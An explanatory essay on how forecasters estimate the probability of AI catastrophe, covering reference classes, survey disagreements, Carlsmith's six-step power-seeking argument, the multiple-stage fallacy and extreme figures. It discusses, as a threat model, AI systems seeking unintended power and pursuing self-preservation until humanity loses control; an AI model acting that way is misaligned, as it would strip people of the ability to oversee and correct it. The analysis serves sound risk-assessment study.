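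Showing that the evidence played no part is usually the hardest step, because people rarely list what went into their number. The critic can ask what probability the forecaster would have given without it. If the answer is 4%, the report has already multiplied their odds by about 2.7, and raising the 10% because of it would count it twice. A forecaster who has never heard of the report hasn't broken Carnap's rule, which covers only evidence a person has, but the critic should tell them about it.

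### Past frequencies

Critics often say that a forecaster has ignored how rarely such things happen. To estimate how rarely, they need a reference class of past cases, such as the drivers in the same city that a car insurer uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction by AI has no reference class. They treat the lack of a good reference class as a matter of degree. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on their data. A country leaving the euro is harder to classify, since it could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these contains any information about whether somebody will build superintelligence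 or lose control of it.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in 2024 that nuclear escalation lacks a clear reference class too. The world has seen one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls. The manager cited James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use to forecasting a present-day American election from the results before the electoral system changed in 1804, but thinks people should still try. The manager also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing articles saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

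The Ukraine example is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. The nuclear example is better, because nobody thinks the rarity of past nuclear wars makes the risk zero, and governments still have to decide how much to worry about it. This explains why people want a number in such cases, but it doesn't show that they can get a good one.

The usual problem with reference classes is that there are too many to choose from. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that an event may belong to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". Rationalists call the AI version of this problem "reference class tennis". One side says that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed humanity, so the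 risk is about 0%. The other says that a more intelligent human species has displaced its predecessor about a dozen times, each time leading to the predecessor's extinction, so the risk is about 100%.

Another reference class gives a figure in between. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* puts the rate of events that kill 10% of the world's population within a decade at 0.2% a year, which implies about a 14% chance of one by 2100. But that rate amounts to only about one event since 1500, and it covers catastrophes of every kind, most of which would leave most people alive.

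Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which you have evidence. If one life table covers people aged 50 to 60, another covers people aged 55 to 65, and Jones belongs in both, then you should look for figures on people aged 55 to 60. The same method applied to AI leads to the class of inventions that are more intelligent than their inventors, which has no past members. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no frequency can settle the matter.

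One alternative is to average over several imperfect reference classes. Freitas Groff (2023) did this in *AI Reference Classes* for the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years. One class was large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas Groff chose the weights partly by intuition and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root of the product. The choice of mean can matter more than the data. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 0.1% and 90% is 45%, and the geometric mean is 3%.

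A critic can't say what the correct base rate is, but can ask about the reference classes a forecaster left out. Someone who gives 0.01% because no invention has ever killed humanity should be able to explain why the extinction of other human species counts for so little. They might answer that AI systems don't compete with people for food and land. That answer may be wrong, but the forecaster hasn't ignored the evidence.

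People who think the worry about AI is silly often compare it to failed doomsday prophecies. The post *Memetic Judo #1* calls this argument valid but weak. The prophets' record is a good reason to ignore a new prophecy, that is, to give it a likelihood ratio of 1, but not to think the event less likely than if the prophet had said nothing. Somebody who worries about AI only because worried people told them to should take the record seriously, but it has little to do with arguments that a listener can check.

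### What other people think

Other people's estimates are evidence too. After Carlsmith published his estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his argument. In May 2023 their median for the same event was 1%. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved towards them somewhat, but not heavily, because he hadn't found their written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He had also allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk was lower than he did before he saw their estimate.

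He accepted that he couldn't ignore the result altogether, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried. The averaging rule for future credences also limits how far he had to move. Say he was at 10% before the review, thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come in below him, and would have gone to 14% if they hadn't. Then their low number should have taken him to 9%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% is 10%. Disagreement is weaker evidence when it is expected, so he would have had to come down much further if he had been confident that they would agree with him.

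How the other people reached their view also matters. An XPT participant commented on Carlsmith's post that people in their part of the tournament had hardly argued, and that the estimates took much less effort than people assume. If the same was true of the reviewers, their 1% should count for less.

A critic who tells Carlsmith to lower his estimate because superforecasters put the risk at 1% may be asking him to count the same opinion twice, since he had already allowed for sceptics like them. The low estimates from the XPT and the Good Judgment review also aren't independent of each other, because superforecasters talk to one another so much.

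Counting the same evidence more than once is an extreme problem with AI models' forecasts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from Grace and colleagues' survey. If each answer were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by more than nine billion, which is absurd. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the survey itself, so the 241 answers may count for little more than one.

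People also hear a biased selection of opinions. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, although the wording and answer format also differed. Someone who adjusted their p(doom) to match that audience would end up with a much higher number than someone who matched the attendees of a machine learning conference.

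### Forecasts of AI progress that missed

The gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was one of the AI results that surprised people in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with the probabilities participants had given them.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
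| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a ratio of between 2 and 4. The combined ratio is probably much nearer 4 than the product of the four ratios, which is about 65. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so multiplying the ratios would count one surprise four times.

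The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their views on long-term risk. So the superforecasters' misses are a poor reason to trust the experts' p(doom) wholesale.

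Recent AI results are a good reason to expect faster progress, which should change a forecaster's p(doom) to the extent that they think the danger depends on speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only those two scenarios. If they gave rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall risk was 3.6%. If recent results have persuaded them that the chance is 60%, their overall risk should now be 6.8%. A forecaster who changes their view of AI progress but keeps the 3.6% has left out evidence.

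The same method shows that the misses can justify only a small increase in a very low estimate. On Hadshar's reading of the XPT, superforecasters who were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have put extinction by AI at about 1%, still well below the AI experts' 3%. Most of the gap comes from the two groups' different views of what would happen after AGI arrives, and accuracy in forecasting MATH results is weak evidence about that.

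### Knowing the arguments

People worried about AI catastrophe often say that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field didn't ask for p(doom), so the survey measures attitudes to the risk rather than probabilities.

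One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

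Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI risk. There were probably only seven of them, because all nine of their published average ratings match multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.57 and 4.29.

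In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, including a summary of the worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a *WIRED* news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's text should probably have changed opinions more than the news article did.

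Eight weeks of discussion left most of a disagreement about AI risk unresolved. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, tried to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The organisers reported that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

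The worried group and the sceptics agreed about much of the future. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

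Going from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. After eight weeks of sharing evidence, it's hard to believe that either the sceptics or the worried group had overlooked anything that strong. They had the same evidence and weighed it differently. One possible exception came up in a comment on the study. The worried group's summary of its own view began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary of that view left this out.

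If a critic describes the evidence to the forecaster, the response will usually show whether the forecaster neglected it or weighed it differently. A forecaster who had neglected it will change their number, or at least admit that they should. One who had weighed it can explain which way it points, roughly how strongly, and why they don't find it stronger. Carnap's rule gives no grounds for criticizing the second forecaster, because it covers which evidence to use, not how much weight each piece deserves.

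Weightings can still be bad. Another commenter suggested checking whether the worried group trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do, they may be wrong, but they aren't making a special exception for AI. One could check the sceptics the same way, by asking whether "the world usually changes slowly" would have produced good forecasts about nuclear weapons in 1935 or language models in 2020.

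### Blaming the community

When neither side has overlooked anything obvious, people tend to explain the other side's estimate by the community it comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, that the AI safety community is something of an echo chamber, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. They add that forecasters overlap with effective altruists, who tend to worry about such risks. That last point fits badly with the XPT, where superforecasters gave far lower probabilities than AI experts did.

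Sceptics' views may also be shaped by their communities. In Field's survey, people working in industry agreed most strongly that the risks are overstated, and people who build AI for a living have an obvious reason to prefer that view. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best predictors of how much a participant in either group would change their forecast was whether their peers changed theirs.

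A social explanation of a forecast can show that the forecaster would have given much the same number whatever the evidence, in which case the number gives other people no information about the risk. This is a good reason to count a group of like-minded forecasters as one opinion or less. It doesn't show that their belief is false, since most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because everyone around them does. It also doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower than theirs, and when it applies to both sides it can't favour either.

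Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set these reasons aside because they find them less persuasive, and because they think people who want to restrict AI development have to justify the numbers they rely on. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to defend a policy, but anyone estimating the risk still has to correct for bias in both directions.

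## Breaking the risk into steps and multiplying

Splitting the catastrophe into steps might show where two people with the same evidence disagree, which comparing their total probabilities won't. Each person gives every step a probability conditional on the steps before it, then multiplies these probabilities to get the total.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the risk of one kind of catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get an estimate of 5%. In this catastrophe, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity loses control to them by 2070.

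1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
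5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives 5.1%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Several people have assigned their own probabilities to the same steps. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, used a three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly tried all six steps and got 69%. The median estimates of the superforecasters who reviewed the argument for Good Judgment are below, along with the estimates of Thorstad, the philosopher who put the risk at about one in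 five million.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% | 30% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% | 98% |
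| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| Stated total | 5%, later over 10% | Over 77% | 1% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. They gave a 42% chance that people would have both the means and the motive to build such AI and would find it much harder to make safe, while he gave 21%. But their numbers for the remaining steps to catastrophe multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%, so they were far more confident that people would deal with the problem.

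Part of that difference comes from the question of whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which is largely an ethical question rather than a prediction about the future. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 40%, which reduces their product by more than half.

Thorstad's overall probability of AI catastrophe is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. His estimate is 400 times lower for the step in which safe AI is much harder to build, and 80 times lower for the step in which humanity permanently loses power. A critic of his total can therefore ask why he is 99.9% sure that safe AI won't be much harder to build.

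### A product of medians

The superforecasters' product is 0.2%, yet their stated total is 1%. As with the XPT's medians, this needn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves.

Multiplying a group's median answers for each step can give a different result from taking the median of their totals, even when everyone has multiplied correctly. Suppose Ann gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cat gives them 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. The two methods agree if everyone's answers fall in the same order on every step, because the same person is then in the middle each time.

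The superforecasters may also have deliberately set their totals higher than their products. The review form included a warning that splitting an argument into many steps might produce numbers that were too low, and a question about whether they would have given a different figure directly. Their answers to separate questions suggest that the number of steps mattered. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these two steps gives 2.4%, more than ten times their six-step product, though over a period 130 years longer.

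A critic needs each person's own numbers to find out whether anyone was inconsistent. Nine of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, gave all six probabilities and a total. Eight of them gave a total within a percentage point of the product of their six probabilities. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44% but who gave a total of 65%.

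### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee for US president. He gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% for all six. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, making an event look improbable by listing enough stages on the way to it. He thought it usually involved three mistakes.

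**Failing to condition on earlier steps.** Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so their chance of passing the second is 82%, and if they pass that too, their chance of passing the third is 89%. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%, seventeen times as high.

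Even people who know the rule find it hard to apply, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. Commenting on Carlsmith's chain, Soares thought that AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so a world that suffered that much damage would probably go on to lose everything. Carlsmith sympathised, and said he had been thinking of raising his 40% for this step for that reason. Raising it to 60% would have made his total 7.7%.

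Conditioning on one step can also lower the probability of another. If AI turns out to be much harder to make safe, companies that know this may be slower to put it to use.

A chain of steps gives the probability of catastrophe by one route and leaves out the others. Carlsmith called his result a lower bound because somebody might, for example, build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two. He also left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to do terrible things.

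**Avoiding extreme values.** People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%, and those who have read a lot about overconfidence may be more reluctant still. Soares pointed out that if you try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, your answers will tend towards 50%, and the product of *n* steps will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it was largely a result of the number of steps.

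Carlsmith's three-step version should help to settle this, because Soares's reasoning implies that using fewer steps should give a higher answer. The steps were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. But Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would randomly assign forecasters who are new to the question to use either three steps or six.

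### The case for multiplying

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so using it is not in itself a mistake. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his numbers were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and how useful it had been, before anyone called it a fallacy.

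A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into steps and multiplied the probabilities all the time. This is some evidence for the method, but it is one person's memory, and the questions were about the near future. Forecasters who had recently seen their multi-step forecasts resolve would also have had feedback that nobody gets on AI catastrophe.

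Direct estimates also have a problem. Carlsmith pointed out that an argument with few or no premises can hide how many things must go a certain way for its conclusion to be true. In his replies to Soares, he gave the extreme example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This prediction combines several unlikely events, and assessing it as a single story would throw away information.

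He thought a good decomposition should split an event into parts that really are separate, and that this takes judgement. If one factor affects several steps, he suggested making it a step of its own. For example, Silver could have asked first whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win the nomination in each case. For AI, the corresponding question might be whether governments are competent enough to respond to serious warnings.

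### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It* and disagreed that doom is nearly certain. He listed five things that might save humanity, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed, and multiplied the chances of failure.

| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
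| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better methods make it safe | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| It is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives 2.6%. He called this insanely high for a risk of that kind, and thought his readers were more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because each probability assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also said that people often make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when an argument needs several things to be true.

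Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that calling the numbers conditional doesn't make them conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his uncertainty by taking "the outside view on each step", which means starting from general experience instead of the details of the case. Harms answered with an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. But multiplying a hundred 99% chances together gives about a 37% chance of surviving every year, and so a 63% chance of doom.

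Applying the same 99% chance of survival to each decade gives a 10% chance of doom over the century, while applying it to each month makes doom nearly certain, so the result depends on the choice of time unit. The 99% also ignores what people would have learned by 2093, since a world that had lived safely with superintelligence for 67 years would have good reason to expect another. The example therefore shows two of the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list, though here they make doom look more likely.

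Harms's most damaging objection to the review is that it counts some reasons twice. The step about better methods assumes that ordinary training has failed. Yet one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that step was that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which is a central part of ordinary training. If this kind of training has already failed, it can't also be a reason to expect success. Harms suggested merging the two steps into one with a 91% chance of success, which is what 70% followed by 70% of the remainder amounts to. People who would hesitate to say 91% directly should question the two 70% estimates.

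Harms at first took ordinary training to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the highly rated ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, said that the blogger had meant current methods in general. Harms accepted this and added a note that much of that section might fail as a result. The objection about double counting still holds, because if ordinary training includes every current method, its failure leaves even fewer methods for the next step.

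Harms also listed what has to happen for a near miss to save humanity. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had written that five things with an 80% chance each all happen only about one time in three. Harms quoted this back at him to argue that 60% was far too high.

This is the same kind of reasoning that Harms was criticizing, and it has the same weakness. An AI that frightened everybody would make uniting, winning and banning all more likely at once. Bentham's Bulldog cited Chernobyl as a disaster that led countries to shut down nuclear power despite low risks, and Harms replied sarcastically that nuclear plants are still running and being built. Some countries did give up nuclear power, but all of them would probably have to respond to a near miss with superintelligence.

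If Bentham's Bulldog accepted most of this and lowered his probability for better methods from 70% to 40% and for the near miss from 60% to 33%, his total would rise from 2.6% to 8.7%. That is still far from the near-certainty of *If Anyone Builds It*. Most of the remaining disagreement is about his 70% for ordinary training, which no rule about multiplying can settle. Harms thinks no existing AI has goals that match what people want, and that current systems only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm.

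### Survival as a chain

Someone can also describe survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. A person trying to look modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of doom 77.5%. Soares said these weren't his numbers, and that he meant to show how much the result depends on which outcome is described as needing every condition to hold.

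Carlsmith rewrote his own argument in terms of survival and got a 95% chance of survival. Soares replied that this tested nothing, because in Carlsmith's version humanity survives if any one of the steps fails. A long list of ways to survive pushes cautious people towards high probabilities of survival, just as a long list of requirements for doom pushes them towards low probabilities of doom.

A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* said that logic decides the matter, because if doom requires A, B and C, then survival requires only that at least one of them is false. That inference is correct, but the commenter assumes that doom requires all three. By the same logic, if survival requires everything on Soares's list, then one failure is enough for doom. The disagreement is therefore about which list contains real requirements.

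Carlsmith found that none of the items on Soares's list was strictly necessary for survival. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years' notice, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. If there is a 20% chance of surviving when at least one item is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%.

Even so, some things do have to go right for humanity to survive. One of Carlsmith's reviewers argued that humanity has to reach a situation in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, so making one particular system safe isn't enough. If twenty companies each have an independent 95% chance of building theirs safely, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. If they all use the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is 95%. Both descriptions seem partly right, since companies copy one another's methods but differ in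 how careful they are.

Svarc, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, discusses a paper that calculates p(doom) by multiplying the chances that each of several "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive, fails. If there are four stories and each has a 50% chance of coming true if the others fail, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.01%. An optimist who wouldn't claim 99.99% confidence in survival if asked directly can reach it by assigning 90% to each of the four stories, so each 90% needs a separate reason.

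### Adding up alternative routes

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways often list them, which creates the opposite bias, toward overestimating the risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates accumulate when you add the probabilities of the routes. If ten routes each have a true probability of 1%, and someone gives each of them 3% because that sounds modest, the total will be 30% instead of 10%.

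Adding is also valid only for routes that can't happen together. Four routes with a 15% chance each add up to 60%, but the chance of at least one is 48% if they are independent, and 15% if they always occur together because they depend on the same underlying failure. As that post notes, people rarely do the sum. They say the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

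Psychologists have studied why lists have this effect. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Splitting a description into its parts tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid.

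In one of their experiments, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%, even though the three categories together cover the same deaths.

Suppose somebody mentally assigns a support of 1 to "an AI catastrophe" and 9 to "no catastrophe". They will put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. If they then consider AI takeover, misuse by terrorists, a war that AI makes worse, and a gradual loss of control separately, the support for these might add up to 2. With "no catastrophe" still a single item, their estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. Listing four ways for things to go well might bring it back down. A list of dangers or a list of safeguards can therefore mislead, and a forecaster who has split one side should try splitting the other.

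Support theory doesn't determine which answer is more accurate. Over 90% of deaths in the United States are from natural causes, so the students' split answers were closer to the true share. But splitting also raised their estimates for unnatural causes, which were already much too high. Listing routes to AI catastrophe may similarly correct a failure of imagination or add to an existing exaggeration, so it is a reason to recheck the total but not to reject it.

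### Signs of an indefensible decomposition

A critic can test a step by asking whether the catastrophe could happen without it. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity would hardly lose all its power without at least a trillion dollars of damage, so including that step leaves out almost no risk. The step requiring strong incentives to build such AI is less essential. Carlsmith thought that cases outside his steps made up less than half of the danger from power-seeking AI, but a share of one half would double his 5% estimate to 10%. Including an unnecessary step is a fault when the author treats the product as the whole risk.

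The critic should also ask how likely the author thinks dangers outside the chain are. According to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog gave an 8% chance to a catastrophe in which people misuse superintelligence. His 2.6% estimate covers only misaligned AI. If the two don't overlap, his p(doom) in the broad sense is over 10%, and quoting it as 2.6% leaves out about three quarters of the risk.

A critic can check whether an author has conditioned a later step on the earlier ones by asking for its probability with and without assuming them. If the two answers are the same, the author should be able to explain why. Carlsmith observed that there is sometimes a good reason, since how hard AI is to make safe may have little to do with when it arrives. The author should also be able to give reasons for the later step's probability that assuming the earlier steps doesn't already rule out.

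Finally, the critic can ask whether the author believes the product. Kokotajlo didn't believe his 44%, but he had a fair explanation: he suspected that multiplying steps gives answers that are too low. Soares likewise said that his real estimate was higher than both of his products. If an author rejects the product and can't explain why, the steps don't support the author's estimate, though the estimate may still be right.

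Quoting Carlsmith's six percentages as the basis for his newer estimate of over 10% mixes two of his opinions. To reach 10%, either some of the steps must be more likely or routes outside the six steps must account for about half the risk. For example, raising the third step from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% would be enough, but that is a different claim from keeping all six percentages and adding five points for scenarios that don't fit the steps.

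## Figures very close to 0% or 100%

Thorstad arrived at a probability of one in five million by multiplying a long chain of modest-looking probabilities. A forecaster who thinks they have proved that nobody can control superintelligence can arrive at almost 100%. Many critics reject such figures before looking at the reasoning. A paper on the safety of particle accelerators helps explain when that is fair.

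### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists might have made a mistake, so one in a billion is only the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

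P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake by the scientists would be by far the most likely explanation.

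A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In physics, the designers of a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of one form of lithium.

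Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but they also examine the safety analysis for an older accelerator at Brookhaven in New York. That analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous particle that might convert the whole Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, over a million times the estimate. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis relied on planets and stars having survived natural collisions, but a planet that had been destroyed would have no observers. When they corrected for this, they got an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion a year. So a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't by itself make disaster likely,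 and anyone using the formula has to defend a value for P(X given not A).

The correction barely changes mid-range figures. The table assumes a 1% chance that each forecaster's argument is wrong, and uses two values for the chance of catastrophe in that case.

| Stated figure | If doom is 5% likely when wrong | If doom is 50% likely when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, 0.00002% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
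| LeCun, taking TechRadar's 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.51% |
| XPT superforecasters' median for 2100, 0.38% | 0.43% | 0.88% |
| Hubinger, taken as 10% | 9.95% | 10.4% |
| Yampolskiy, 99.999999% | 99.05% | 99.5% |

### Yampolskiy's nines

The 99.999999% figure comes from TechRadar's list, and in interviews Yampolskiy has mostly gone along with numbers his hosts proposed. If his argument makes doom practically certain when it is sound, but there is a 1% chance that it is mistaken and the odds of doom are even in that case, the probability of doom falls to about 99.5%. The chance of survival rises from one in 100 million to one in 200. With the same even odds, keeping all eight nines would require a chance of error below 2 in 100 million.

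He doesn't claim to be that reliable. When the host of Digital Disruption asked why his figure wasn't 100%, he said that he could be wrong and that one of his proofs might not be solid. He also said there was a tiny chance that people will choose not to build superintelligence.

A 99.999999% probability that AI will destroy humanity leaves a 1 in 100 million chance for all other outcomes combined, including an asteroid destroying humanity first. If an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens once every 66 million years, the chance of one in the next twelve months is about 1 in 66 million, which is more than the figure leaves for all those outcomes.

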